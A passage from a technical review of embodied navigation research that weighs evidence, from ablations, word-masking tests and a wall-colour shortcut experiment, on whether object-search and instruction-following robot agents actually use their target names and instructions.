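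$$\pi(a \mid o, g) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{explore}}(a \mid o) & \text{until the robot has seen } g \\ \pi_{\text{approach}}(a \mid o, g) & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

If this agent starts from the same place and looks for a toilet in one run and a refrigerator in the next, it will take the same path until one of the two comes into view. Its exploration is goal-insensitive, even at a junction where the two targets require different turns. The agent as a whole is not, since it ends up at different objects. Below, we call this kind of exploration target-blind.

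Exploration that ignores the target is a strong baseline. In five homes from the Gibson collection of 3D scans, Chaplot and colleagues' frontier explorer found the target in 40.3% of episodes, while an agent that moved at random found it in 0.4%. They also used reinforcement learning to train two neural networks that go directly from camera images to actions. These networks received the target's name at every step but succeeded in only 8.2% and 15.9% of episodes. Both had done much better in training, and Chaplot and colleagues concluded that the networks had memorised where objects were in the training homes.

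### Searching four rooms

An agent can ignore the target during its search and still get a perfect success rate. In an invented example, a house has four rooms, the target is equally likely to be in any of them, and each room the agent visits adds the same distance to its path. The agent has time to visit all four and always recognises the target when it enters the right room.

A target-blind agent visits the rooms in a fixed order. It always succeeds, and on average it visits (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 rooms. The shortest path is always one room long, so its SPL is

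$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.52.$$

An agent that could tell from the name which room to enter would also succeed every time, but with an SPL of 1. The two agents would therefore have the same success rate but different SPLs.

Real agents can only make an educated guess about which room holds the target. Suppose an agent that uses the name picks the right room first 70% of the time, and the target is otherwise equally likely to be in each of the remaining three. This agent visits 1.6 rooms on average and has an SPL of about 0.81. If there is time for only two rooms, the success rate drops to 50% for the target-blind agent and 80% for the guided agent. The success rate can therefore reveal target-blind search too, but only when time is short. Object-goal benchmarks commonly allow 500 actions, which lets an agent search much of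 a small flat but far less of a house with several floors.

Any wasted movement lowers SPL, though, so it doesn't measure goal use alone. Even an excellent searcher can't get an SPL of 1 in an unfamiliar house, because the target's name doesn't reveal its exact location. An ablation that removes the name only from exploration measures goal use more cleanly.

### What the name adds to the search

Chaplot and colleagues came close to this comparison with their system SemExp, which won the 2020 Habitat Challenge. SemExp builds a map that records the positions of objects as well as obstacles. Every 25 steps, a trained network takes the map and the target's name as input and picks a place to go next. If the target is already on the map, the system skips the network and goes straight there. In an ablation, they replaced the network with one trained to see as much of the building as possible, regardless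 of the target. Success fell from 54.4% to 45.0% and SPL from 0.199 to 0.148. The two networks differed in their rewards as well as their inputs, so the ablation measures the effect of training for the target and not just of knowing its name.

Most of the fall in SPL came from the lower success rate. The average efficiency of the successful episodes, which is SPL divided by the success rate, fell only from 0.37 to 0.33. SemExp had 500 steps per episode, so the target-blind version probably often ran out of time, as in the example with time for only two rooms.

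Wu and colleagues tested VoroNav, a system that plans a robot's movements on a Voronoi graph, a network of paths that stay equally far from the nearest obstacles on either side. The robot stops at junctions, where it can see a lot at once. VoroNav describes the view in each direction to the language model GPT-3.5, which estimates how likely the target is to be there. In HM3D, a set of scanned buildings, the robot succeeded in 42.0% of episodes with the language model and 38.7% without it. In HSSD, a set of artificial homes, the language model raised the success rate by only 0.7 percentage points.

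The gain may be small partly because of how VoroNav scores directions. A direction gets two points if it leads to unexplored space, one point if the robot has not already been there, and between zero and one point from the language model. The language model's score can therefore do little more than break ties between directions that are equally good for exploring. The ablation measures what the name adds under this scoring, which gives it the lowest priority.

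The two kinds of exploration performed more equally in *AERR-Nav* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where two versions of the system nearly tied. One version scores each frontier by how well the view there matches the target and the things usually found near it, with a bonus for frontiers close to the robot. When the target is a toilet, for example, a bathtub raises the score. The other version scores each frontier by how much a visit would reduce the robot's uncertainty. This second version is not strictly target-blind, however, because its estimate of uncertainty also uses the target-matching scores.

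The table compares the versions of each system, with the caveat that the last two rows are only approximately target-blind.

| System and buildings | Success, target-blind | Success, target-guided | SPL, target-blind | SPL, target-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemExp, Gibson | 45.0% | 54.4% | 0.148 | 0.199 |
| VoroNav, HM3D | 38.7% | 42.0% | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| VoroNav, HSSD | 40.3% | 41.0% | 0.222 | 0.232 |
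| AERR-Nav, HM3D | 66.8% | 67.2% | 0.311 | 0.293 |
| AERR-Nav, MP3D | 41.8% | 41.1% | 0.155 | 0.148 |

Using the target's name helped SemExp and VoroNav, but it did not account for most of the successes in any of these systems. Better target-blind exploration can help more. In HM3D, Wu and colleagues' frontier explorer succeeded in 33.7% of episodes with an SPL of 0.153. Switching to the Voronoi graph, still without using the name, raised SPL by 0.080, about three times as much as then adding the language model. The target-blind Voronoi robot also beat L3MVN, an earlier system that uses a language model to choose among frontiers. L3MVN succeeded in 35.2% of episodes with the same object detector. So a low SPL, or a large gain in SPL, may have nothing to do with whether the agent uses its goal.

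The name can still help in AERR-Nav, despite the near tie. Weighting the two scores equally raised success in HM3D to 68.5%, above either score alone. The best weighting, which shifts between the two scores during the episode, reached 69.3%, and success rose to 72.3% when Huang and colleagues also consulted GPT-4o at doorways. GPT-4o could reason, for instance, that a bed is unlikely to be in a bathroom. Knowledge about the target seems to help most when the robot uses it at a few important choices and otherwise explores efficiently. *LERR-Nav* (2026) similarly warns that methods that depend heavily on such scores often explore inefficiently.

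A system can also do well while rarely using the name to choose a direction. ASCENT, the best earlier system in Huang and colleagues' comparison, succeeded in 65.4% of HM3D episodes. They say it mostly goes to the nearest frontier and uses its language model only when no frontier is close by.

### Recognition matters more than direction

In many of these systems, the target's name matters most for recognising the target. When Chaplot and colleagues gave SemExp perfect labels for every object in view, success rose from 54.4% to 73.1%, twice the gain from its target-guided exploration. In most of the remaining failures, the robot never found the object.

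*Exploring the Reliability of Foundation Model-Based Frontier Selection* (Yuan, Unlu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the failures of three systems by cause. All three used the same detector, but one went to the nearest frontier, one had a single language model choose a frontier, and one took a vote among three models. The rate of exploration errors, in which the robot never saw the target for reasons other than detection or path planning, was 14.3% for the nearest-frontier system, 10.6% for the single model and 9.2% for the vote. Most failures were detection errors, in which the robot overlooked the target or mistook something else for it, and their rate was about 41% for all three systems. A better choice of frontier could therefore reduce only a fairly small share of the failures.

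These systems divide the labour by design, but a network can develop a similar division through training. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* (Ye, Batra and colleagues, 2021) trained a single network to search for objects, rewarding it for visiting new areas as well as for finding the target. The network's inputs included the target's name and the share of the camera image that the target occupied. Removing the second input lowered the success rate from 34.4% to 20.3%, although the network could in principle have worked out the share from the name and a labelled image, both of which it still received.

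Ye and colleagues also looked for signs that the network was reasoning about where objects belong. Simple decoders trained on its internal state recovered almost nothing about which room the agent was in or how far away the target was. The researchers concluded that the agent seemed to make little use of the meaning of its surroundings while exploring. Some of its failures fit this conclusion, such as going outdoors to look for a bed. In others, the agent approached the target early in the episode and then walked past it, probably because it could still earn rewards for visiting new areas. The decoders could have missed information stored in a more complicated form, so the evidence is not conclusive, but it suggests that the network mainly explored without regard to the target and relied on a signal that the target was in view.

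### Answering questions after a random walk

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Foundation Models into Physical-World Agents Pushes the Frontier of Long-Horizon Navigation*, ran a similar comparison with a much stronger model in charge. Their system answers questions about a house. A large vision-language model reads the question and sends requests, such as to search the kitchen counters for a coffee maker, to a separate navigator that determines how the robot moves. The model then studies the images from the trip and decides whether to answer or look further. Lei and colleagues kept this model the same and swapped the navigator.

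The system answered 60.9% of 500 multiple-choice questions correctly with a navigator that walked at random, 65.3% with frontier exploration, and 69.3% with StreamVLN, a navigator that follows language. It scored highest, 74.0%, with Qwen-RobotNav-8B. The random walker and the frontier explorer did not use any of the requests about where to look, yet the system scored only 4 points lower with frontier exploration than with StreamVLN.

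The vision-language model still received the question, so the system as a whole still had a goal. The model could pick out the relevant images regardless of how the robot had come across them. A simpler version that used only one panorama from the starting point answered 58.4% of the questions correctly, about as many as the full system with the random walker. Many of the questions evidently don't require a purposeful search, and for those the choice of navigator can't matter much. The navigators also differ in more than their use of language, since StreamVLN might move through a house more competently than the frontier explorer. Sending StreamVLN irrelevant requests would help to separate the effect of language from that of navigation skill.

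On a real four-legged robot, the difference became much larger when the search covered more ground. Within a single room, the system succeeded in 70% of episodes with frontier exploration and 90% with Qwen-RobotNav. The rates were 60% and 85% in searches across several rooms, and 15% and 60% in searches of more than 20 metres. Each rate comes from only 20 episodes, but the widening gap fits the four-room example, since ignoring the request matters much more when the robot doesn't have time to look everywhere.

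### Agents that search in the right room

Some agents clearly do use the name to decide where to look. SemExp, for example, gained more than nine points from target-guided exploration. When Chaplot and colleagues ran the system on a real robot with a potted plant as the target, it often chose to visit places where a plant was likely to be. *Learning Semantic Priors for Autonomous Target Search* (2026) reports that a planner with learned priorities found targets more efficiently than a version that only tried to cover the building.

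In *ZSON*, Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) give the most direct demonstration, because they changed only the words. Their agent uses CLIP, a network that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, with similar embeddings for a picture and its caption. They trained the agent to find where a photograph had been taken, given the photograph's embedding. They could then use a phrase in place of the photograph, although the agent had never practised with language.

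The agent started just inside the front door of a house and was asked to find a "bathroom sink" in some runs and a "kitchen sink" in others. It went to the correct room each time without entering the other one. It did the same when the phrase only implied the room, as in "sink and a stove". A target-blind explorer would have started on the same route in every case and stopped at the first sink it saw. The agent must have learned in training what the way to a kitchen looks like.

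The demonstration is small, with four phrases and five runs of each. Two of the phrases also named the room, which is more help than an agent usually gets. Success on the standard task was modest, at 25.5% in HM3D. Majumdar and colleagues add that an agent that expects objects to be in their usual places may struggle when one is not, such as a stove in a bedroom. Any search that relies on such expectations has this risk, and how serious it is depends on what the agent does after its first guess is wrong.

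### The wall-colour experiment

An agent that uses the name to choose a direction may still be looking for the wrong thing. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, designed an experiment to produce this error. In computer-generated houses with three rooms, they painted every kitchen red, every bedroom green and every living room blue. Each house contained nine possible targets, three to a room. The kitchen had the fridge, the kettle and the apple, for example, and the bedroom had the bed, the dresser and the alarm clock. Each object appeared once per house and looked the same in every house. They also removed the windows and wall decorations, so that only the layout and, later, the wall colours would vary.

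They trained EmbCLIP, a leading object-search agent that uses CLIP to process images, in 20 of these houses. The agent received the camera image and the name of the target. It was rewarded for getting closer to the target and, above all, for stopping at it. Wall colour never affected the reward. They then tested the agent in five new layouts, where it could not rely on remembered positions, and ran 1,080 episodes for each set of colour changes.

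With the familiar colours, the agent succeeded in 68% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.39. When Hoftijzer and colleagues repainted only the room that contained the target, leaving the furniture and layout unchanged, success fell to 30% and SPL to 0.13.

This fall alone doesn't show what the agent was looking for. The new colour always came from one of the other two rooms, so a green bedroom might turn red or blue. That left no green room in the house, and the agent may have failed simply because it could not find that colour. The more informative tests repainted two or three rooms. In the houses that Hoftijzer and colleagues called nondeceptive, the target's usual colour was still missing. In the deceptive houses, a different room had that colour, so an agent looking for the bed might find a green living room and a blue bedroom.

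Deceptive changes hurt the agent's performance most, even more than several nondeceptive changes at once, and led to shorter episodes. When the familiar colour was missing, the agent tended to wander through much of the house before failing. When the colour was in the wrong room, it seemed to go there, search briefly and give up. In one illustrated run, the agent entered a green living room and ended the episode when it saw the sofa, without searching the bedroom. Hoftijzer and colleagues concluded from success rates, distances, episode lengths and example routes that the agent had learned to look for a colour. Counting how often it entered the wrongly coloured room first would have been more direct, but it is hard to otherwise explain why the agent failed more and finished sooner when the colour was moved.

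### Using the name to pursue a colour

The wall-colour agent must have been using its goal input, the name of the target, because it succeeded in 68% of episodes in the familiar houses. With nine equally common targets, an agent without the name would succeed in about one episode in nine, or somewhat more if several targets stood close together.

During its search, however, the agent seems to have used the name mainly to select a wall colour, green for "bed" and red for "fridge". This rule worked well in the training houses because the colour was visible from a distance and always led to the right room. Changing the name from "bed" to "fridge" would correctly send the agent to a different room. The colour is therefore a proxy goal, like the corner of the maze where the cheese had always been, except that here the name determines which proxy the agent pursues.

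The wall-colour agent is almost the reverse of a frontier explorer, which ignores the name while it searches and then uses it to recognise the object. Repainting the bedroom would not change the frontier explorer's route, and it would eventually find the bed as long as its detector still worked. The wall-colour agent used the name from the beginning, which made it do worse once the colours had changed. Making an agent's movements more sensitive to the name helps only if the agent associates the name with the right thing.

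The colour rule also resembles the knowledge researchers want an agent to have. "Fridges are in kitchens" and "fridges are near red walls" are both rules that help in the training houses. The first is more likely to hold elsewhere, but it has exceptions too. An agent that tries the kitchen first and then checks the other rooms uses the rule only as a clue. In the deceptive houses, the wall-colour agent behaved more like an agent that treats the kitchen itself as the goal.

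Hoftijzer and colleagues tried to repair the agent without repainting the training houses. They used CLIP to convert the phrases "red wall", "green wall" and "blue wall" into embeddings, and added the difference between two of them to the embedding of the camera image:

$$I' = I + \alpha\,(T_i - T_j)$$

Here *I* is the embedding of the image, *T*ᵢ and *T*ⱼ are the embeddings of two of the phrases, and *α*, set to 50, controls the size of the change. Adding "blue wall" minus "green wall" to an image of a green bedroom should give roughly the embedding of a blue bedroom. Three phrases give six possible differences, and the agent received one at random at each step. The colour it perceived no longer reliably indicated which room it was in, so it had to learn from something else.

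They tested the repair on a second, weaker version of EmbCLIP. Repainting the target's room cut this version's success rate from 45% to 14% without the repair, and from 39% to 30% with it. The repaired agent thus depended much less on colour, but its success rate in the familiar houses was six points lower.

The method works only if somebody knows about the shortcut and can describe it. Hoftijzer and colleagues acknowledge that randomising the paint in the simulator would probably have dealt with wall colours, and they intended language for shortcuts that are harder to remove by randomisation. For example, if pillows in the training houses are usually on beds, an agent may learn to look for pillows in the bedroom and never check the sofa. Its designers would have to notice that pattern before they could write a phrase to counter it.

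## Changing the instruction given to a trained agent

To find out whether a trained agent uses its instruction, researchers change the instruction without retraining the agent and check whether it acts differently. Training a new agent without the instruction is a different test, and the two can give very different results on the same benchmark. On R2R, the best agent that Thomason and colleagues trained without instructions came within five points of their best full agent in unseen buildings. A stronger agent trained by Jain and colleagues depended on its instructions for most of its successes, completing 41.1% of episodes with them but only 13.0% when they were removed at test time.

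### Blank instructions and redundant words

The fall from 41.1% to 13.0% may exaggerate how much the agent used its instructions. It had never received a blank instruction in training, so it may have failed partly because the input was unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues tested this by giving the agent arbitrary instructions from the validation set, which had the usual length and wording but did not describe the route. The results were similar to those with no instruction, so the unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain the fall. But a wrong instruction misleads an agent that follows it, which could by coincidence lower the score about as much as a confusing blank instruction.

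Researchers can also remove only some of the words in the instruction. They then compare the drop in the agent's performance with the drop from removing the same number of words at random, which damages the sentence equally.

Redundant wording causes the opposite error, making an agent seem to ignore a word it normally uses. Suppose the instruction is to turn left into the kitchen and stop by the sink, and only one doorway leads to a kitchen. If "left" is deleted, the agent can still find the kitchen, so taking the same route doesn't show that it ignored "left" in the original instruction. Changing "left" to "right" is a harder test because the agent can no longer follow both the direction and the noun.

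### Masking nouns and directions

*Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2021) tested nine trained agents on R2R, on the English part of RxR, and on Touchdown, a benchmark in which agents follow written directions through street-level photographs of Manhattan. It changed the instructions only at test time. One test replaced every noun with a placeholder, which removed about six words from an average R2R instruction. Another replaced the words "left", "right", "back", "front", "forward" and "stop", of which an R2R instruction has about two. Each test had a control that masked the same number of randomly chosen words.

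The table shows each agent's normal success rate and the percentage of that rate it lost, so a loss of 50% would mean half as many successes. On Touchdown, an agent succeeds if it stops at the goal or at a neighbouring point.

| Benchmark and agent | Normal success | Nouns masked | Random control | Directions masked | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, EnvDrop | 49.8% | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
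| R2R, FAST | 63.9% | −38% | −26% | −23% | −12% |
| R2R, Recurrent-VLN-BERT | 53.3% | −21% | −8% | −15% | −4% |
| R2R, PREVALENT | 57.1% | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |
| RxR, CLIP-ViL | 40.2% | −48% | −35% | −39% | −14% |
| RxR, HAMT | 52.5% | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |
| Touchdown, RCONCAT | 11.8% | −34% | −44% | −73% | −22% |
| Touchdown, ARC | 15.2% | −36% | −55% | −90% | −23% |
| Touchdown, VLN-Transformer | 16.1% | −6% | −15% | −45% | −8% |

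EnvDrop lost 36% of its successes when nouns were masked, but it also lost 31% when random words were masked, so the first figure is weak evidence that it relied heavily on nouns. Recurrent-VLN-BERT and PREVALENT coped much better with random masks. Both are Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and Transformers of this kind are usually trained early on to fill in masked words. A placeholder is probably a less unusual input for them, and they may be better at inferring the word it replaced.

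Masking nouns hurt every indoor agent's performance more than masking random words did, and so did masking direction words, so the indoor agents were using both. Each direction word seems to have mattered more than each noun, because on R2R masking about two direction words caused nearly as large a drop beyond the random-masking control as masking about six nouns. Masking direction words hurt performance more on RxR, where routes often approach the goal indirectly. On R2R, an agent can make up for some missing directions by heading for the destination.

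Outdoors, the agents depended heavily on direction words, but masking nouns reduced their performance less than masking random words did. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the agents' image networks were too weak to recognise much in a busy street.

The Transformer agents did worse on all three benchmarks when the nouns were replaced with random other nouns than when they were masked, which suggests that the agents were matching the nouns to something they saw.

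### Hiding the objects themselves

If an agent told to walk past the sofa looks for a sofa, it should do worse when the sofa is hidden. Zhu and colleagues tested this by painting over every object mentioned in the instruction with the average colour of its surroundings. All four R2R agents still succeeded in more than 44% of episodes. They lost between 5% and 24% of their successes, compared with between 3% and 19% when the same number of random objects were hidden, so the named objects were hardly more important than any others.

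Zhu and colleagues concluded that the agents may not reliably connect words to the right objects. The worry is fair, but the test allows a milder explanation. Its "object words" were nouns, including "hallway" and "room", which can't be painted over as a sofa can. About 35 objects were visible from an average R2R viewpoint, and the instruction mentioned only about five of them. With those five hidden, an agent told to enter the bathroom could still recognise it from the other 30. When the researchers hid all visible objects, the R2R agents lost 34% to 67% of their successes, so they were using objects, but they may have used them more to recognise places than to find individual landmarks.

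In another test, Zhu and colleagues mirrored some of the views, so that a door on the left appeared on the right. The R2R agents then succeeded 30% to 59% less often, which the researchers took as further evidence that indoor agents understand directions. This is weaker evidence than the result from masking words, because a mirrored view also shows doorways where there are none, which could make even an agent with no instruction fail more often.

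### Agents that choose among whole routes

The agents in the previous two tests mostly choose one viewpoint at a time. Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, also tested agents that rank whole routes. For these agents, a search program proposes up to 30 routes from the starting point. The agent then compares the instruction with the images along each route and picks the best match.

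Hahn and colleagues tested two route-ranking agents, VLN-BERT and AirBERT, and one step-by-step agent, Recurrent-VLN-BERT, which Zhu and colleagues had also tested. At test time, Hahn and colleagues masked different kinds of words, including a list of 13 spatial words such as "left", "right", "through", "past" and "up". In a final test, they swapped "left" and "right". The table gives success rates in unseen R2R buildings.

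| Change to the instruction | VLN-BERT (ranks routes) | AirBERT (ranks routes) | Recurrent-VLN-BERT (step by step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 66.5% | 62.8% |
| Nouns masked | 43.7% | 49.9% | 43.9% |
| Verbs masked | 55.8% | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| Spatial words masked | 55.6% | 64.6% | 49.6% |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 55.6% | 65.8% | 54.7% |
| "Left" and "right" exchanged | 56.1% | 66.0% | 46.7% |

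The route-ranking agents relied almost entirely on nouns. Telling them to turn right instead of left made practically no difference. Masking the nouns lowered VLN-BERT's score by 12 points, while masking the spatial words lowered it by 0.3. Hahn and colleagues did not include a control with random masks, but the number of missing words can't explain this difference, because nouns are only about twice as common as spatial words in R2R instructions (28% of words compared with 13%).

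The step-by-step agent, by contrast, lost 8 points when "left" and "right" were missing and 16 when they were swapped, so it must often have followed the wrong direction. Unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain the loss, because swapping the two words leaves a normal sentence with no placeholders. The finding that leading agents used only nouns therefore applies to the agents that rank routes, and it is a very clear case of partial goal use.

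Hahn and colleagues think the ranking procedure makes directions unnecessary. An agent that can see every candidate route in advance only has to find the one that passes a piano and ends at a bed, and the buildings in R2R are so different that such landmarks are often unique. A step-by-step agent has to choose a doorway before seeing what lies beyond it. Directions may also appear unnecessary because they had already helped select the candidates. This would happen if the program that proposed the routes used the original instruction, and the test would not detect it.

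The same caution applies to VLN-BERT's 30.2% success rate with every word masked. They attribute this result to biases in the data, but a good list of candidates could also have helped.

Further training made VLN-BERT somewhat more sensitive to directions. Hahn and colleagues trained it to reject routes whose images were in the wrong order and to predict masked spatial words. Its success rate rose to 60.6%, and swapping "left" and "right" now lowered that rate by 3.2 points. But adding about 6,000 automatically written instructions with many directions and few objects made almost no difference.

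### Masking words in training as well

Schumann and Riezler (2022), in *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas*, masked the same kinds of words on Touchdown, but in training as well as at test time. Masking nouns barely changed their agent's success rate. Masking direction words lowered it significantly, though the agent still performed well by the standards of the task. By contrast, the outdoor agent ARC in the study by Zhu and colleagues lost 90% of its successes without direction words.

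The two results can both be right because the agents were trained differently. ARC had learned to rely on direction words and could not adjust when they were masked. The agent that Schumann and Riezler trained never had those words, and they believe it learned to infer the directions from the surrounding text. Direction words can therefore be vital to one agent even if another can learn to partly compensate for their absence. The agents also differed in design. ARC has a separate component that decides when to stop, and "stop" was one of the masked words, which may be why masking hurt ARC's performance more than that of the other outdoor agents.

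Across the studies, outdoor agents made little use of nouns, and Schumann and Riezler offer evidence about why. They tested their agent in a part of Manhattan that it had not seen in training, using a second set of instructions written from maps. It completed 30.3% of routes with images and 30.5% without them. It could navigate without images because it also received the number of streets leaving each junction, and its success rate fell sharply when they removed that information. An agent that gets so little from its images cannot use a phrase such as "the shop with the red sign".

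On Touchdown, images raised the success rate in the unseen area from 9.5% to 14.9%. They helped mainly by getting the agent to face the right way at the start. When the researchers supplied the correct actions for the rest of the route, the agent chose the right starting direction 84% of the time with images and 61% without them. Even on Touchdown, images did not help the agent choose the correct turns at junctions.

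How much a word matters thus depends on what other information the agent can use. Nouns help indoor agents because they can recognise at least some of the things the nouns describe. The outdoor agents in Manhattan mostly had to decide which way to turn, and they could hardly tell one corner from another by sight.

### Reaching the destination by another route

All of these masking tests count arrivals, so they can miss an agent that disregards the route but still reaches its end. Jain and colleagues designed the CLS measure to detect such an agent. It is the product of a coverage score *C* and a length score *L*:

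$$C = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} e^{-d(r,P)/d_0}, \qquad E = C\,\ell_R, \qquad L = \frac{E}{E + |E - p|}, \qquad \text{CLS} = C \cdot L$$

*R* is the set of points on the described path, and *d*(*r*, *P*) is the distance from a point *r* in that set to the nearest point on the agent's path. The constant *d*₀ is the permitted stopping distance, 3 metres on R2R. A point that the agent visits adds 1 to the sum, and a point it misses adds less the further it is from the agent's path. *E* is the described path's length, *ℓ*ᵣ, multiplied by the coverage, which gives the expected length of a path with that coverage. *L* falls if the agent's path length, *p*, is greater or less than *E*.

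Suppose an instruction leads along three sides of a square, each 6 metres long, with a point at every corner. An agent crosses the open side instead and reaches the destination after 6 metres. It visits two of the four points and misses the others by 6 metres, so *C* is (1 + 0.14 + 0.14 + 1)/4, or about 0.57. The expected length is 0.57 × 18, or about 10.2 metres, which makes *L* about 0.71 and CLS about 0.40. Its SPL is 1, the maximum. An agent that follows the instruction exactly has a CLS of 1 and an SPL of 0.33.

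On R2R itself, CLS adds little because every described path is a shortest path. Jain and colleagues found that rewarding an agent for path fidelity as well as arrival raised its CLS only from 47.4 to 50.9. The agents trained with and without the fidelity reward also depended on the instruction to a similar extent. Given only the last five words, they succeeded in 22.2% and 23.2% of episodes, down from about 41% with the full instruction. Those words usually describe where to stop, and including them restored about a third of the success rate the agents lost when they had no instruction.

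In unseen buildings, the longer, joined routes averaged 20.2 metres, twice the direct distance to the goal. On these routes, the agent rewarded only for arrival kept to the described path much less closely than the other agent, but it had the higher SPL, 10.2 against 7.7, so choosing between them by SPL would have favoured it.

Shortening the instruction did not lower that agent's CLS of 20.4, but the score had little room to fall, since a program that wandered at random scored 22.3. In familiar buildings, the agent's CLS fell from 40.4 with the full instruction to 35.1 with only the last five words and 33.3 with no instruction, so it did use the earlier part of the instruction a little, at least there. The agent rewarded for fidelity used the earlier part more, and its CLS fell from 55.3 to 39.3 with only the last five words.

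### Agents built on vision-language models

Most current navigation agents start from a large model that has already learned from huge numbers of images and texts. In September 2026, Makowski and colleagues tested four of them. CorrectNav, DualVLN and AwareVLN each succeed in about 65% of R2R-CE episodes, and NaVILA succeeds in about 54%. The researchers placed each agent at points along the correct route, altered one of its inputs, and compared the movement it now planned with the one it had planned before. Their intervention score measures the difference:

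$$\delta = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\Big[\text{MSE}(x_j, \tilde{x}_j) + \lambda\,\angle(\phi_j, \tilde{\phi}_j)\Big]$$

Here *h* is the number of actions the agent plans at once, *x*ⱼ is where it would be after the first *j* of them, and *φ*ⱼ is the direction it would face. The symbols with a tilde are the same quantities after the alteration. MSE is the mean squared error between the two positions, and *λ* sets how much a turn counts relative to a step. A score of zero means the agent would move exactly the same way.

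Makowski and colleagues deleted one, three or five words at a time from the instruction at about 100 decision points. They also marked the part of each instruction that mattered for the next decision, such as "go down the stairs and turn right". The table shows how often no deletion had any effect, and how often the word with the largest effect was in the marked part.

| Agent | No deletion had any effect | Most influential word was relevant |
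|---|---|---|
| NaVILA | 2.78% | 34.26% |
| DualVLN | 20.37% | 40.74% |
| CorrectNav | 32.41% | 50.93% |
| AwareVLN | 48.15% | 41.67% |

Makowski and colleagues think AwareVLN could infer the missing words from those nearby. Some decision points were also not forks, so the instruction did not always matter. The results therefore do not show that AwareVLN ignores its instructions half the time.

NaVILA nearly always reacted to deletions, including many that should not have mattered. Its most influential word was relevant 34% of the time, hardly more than the 29% for its 15 most influential words, which is about half the length of a typical R2R instruction. NaVILA was also the least successful of the four agents on the benchmark. More sensitivity isn't always better, because an agent should change course when the relevant words change and stay on course otherwise.

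To make it harder for an agent to fill the gaps, Makowski and colleagues then replaced words with their opposites, beginning at the start of the instruction and covering more of it each time. If an agent keeps track of its progress, changes to the first sentence should affect its decisions early in the route but not near the end, when it has already carried that sentence out. CorrectNav and DualVLN roughly fitted this pattern. Their later decisions changed only when the replacements reached the later parts of the instruction.

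NaVILA reacted strongly to the text early on but much less towards the end, even when most of the instruction was wrong. The researchers think the instruction sets NaVILA's initial direction and what it sees mostly determines the rest, but they note that this doesn't prove it ignores the later text. AwareVLN depended less on the text at the beginning than at the end, and it behaved erratically near the end however few words the researchers had replaced. They could not explain why.

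StreamVLN also shows some sign of fading attention. In the forks that Sun and colleagues built, it produced the same actions under both instructions 30.8% of the time when the part it had already completed was short, and 35.6% when it was long. This effect is in the same direction as NaVILA's but much smaller.

Makowski and colleagues also blurred the images that the agents keep from earlier in the route. The agents' plans depended on these images too, so none of the agents relied on a single input. This fits with results from the *NavTrust* benchmark (2026), where seven navigation methods did substantially worse when their images, depth readings or instructions were corrupted.

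All of the intervention scores come from fixed positions on correct routes, so they can't show whether a changed plan was wrong or whether the agent would have recovered a few steps later. The researchers repeated the blurring test over whole episodes, and the results didn't match what the plans' sensitivity had suggested. AwareVLN's plans had been less sensitive to blurred memories than NaVILA's, but its success rate fell from 58% to 16% when 90% of the remembered images were blurred. CorrectNav's success rate fell only from 56% to 36%, although its plans had been quite sensitive. The researchers did not run whole episodes with altered instructions, so nobody knows how many of the changed plans in the deletion and antonym tests would have led the agents to the wrong place.

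A changed plan also doesn't show that the agent followed the new words. Sun and colleagues point out that a damaged or reversed instruction may not describe any possible route, so there is no correct response to compare the agent with. Their forks avoid this problem because each instruction has a known correct branch. FutureNav changed its actions at the forks slightly more often than StreamVLN did, but changing the instruction raised the probability of the correct actions less for FutureNav than for StreamVLN. Frequent changes may mean that an agent is easily disturbed.

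### When the instruction leaves the route open

Some of these failures may be due to the instructions. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, argue that many instructions don't contain enough information to determine the route. They distinguish directional ambiguity, where the words fit several paths, from docking ambiguity, where the words fit several stopping places. For example, an agent told to walk through the door in a room with three doors can pick the wrong one without ignoring the instruction.

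To measure how common this is, they took 100 successful and 100 failed episodes of StreamVLN on R2R-CE. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the instruction and ten images from the correct route, and asked each model whether either kind of ambiguity was present. On average, the models labeled 48.3% of the failed episodes and 22.7% of the successful ones as directionally ambiguous. For docking ambiguity, the rate was 17.7 percentage points higher in failed episodes.

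Wang and colleagues say that ambiguity directly increases the likelihood of failure, but their data only show that the two occur together. A building with many similar doors makes an instruction more ambiguous and also makes navigation harder in other ways. Rewriting the ambiguous instructions more precisely and running the same agent again would test whether ambiguity causes the failures. It can't explain all of them, since the models labeled the direction clear in about half. People usually reach the goal on both R2R and RxR, so most instructions must contain enough information for a person.

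The argument limits what the masking studies can establish. If the masked words did not specify which door to take, it is sensible for an agent to behave the same without them. The argument applies less to the forks that Sun and colleagues used, where the instructions specify a branch, even if some of those instructions are awkwardly joined.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent, StereoNav, that receives the goal's location along with the instruction. A red dot in its camera images marks the goal or, when the goal is out of view, the side it lies on. In a simple version of the agent, adding the dot raised the success rate from 34.4% to 52.3%. They see the dot as a remedy for vague instructions, but it would also help an agent that used clear instructions poorly.

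Moving the dot by an average of 2 metres, with the instruction unchanged, reduced StereoNav's success rate from 72.8% to 50.6%. The share of episodes in which it came close enough to the goal at some point fell only from 76.6% to 71.5%. It was still reaching the right area but often stopping in the wrong place. Since the instruction still described the correct place to stop, the agent seems to have followed the dot over the instruction.

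## Why training can leave the goal unused

StereoNav probably followed the dot because the dot had nearly always been enough in training and the instruction added little. The same can happen without a dot if an agent's observations are enough to predict what the expert did next. A network can then learn to copy the expert well without using the goal.

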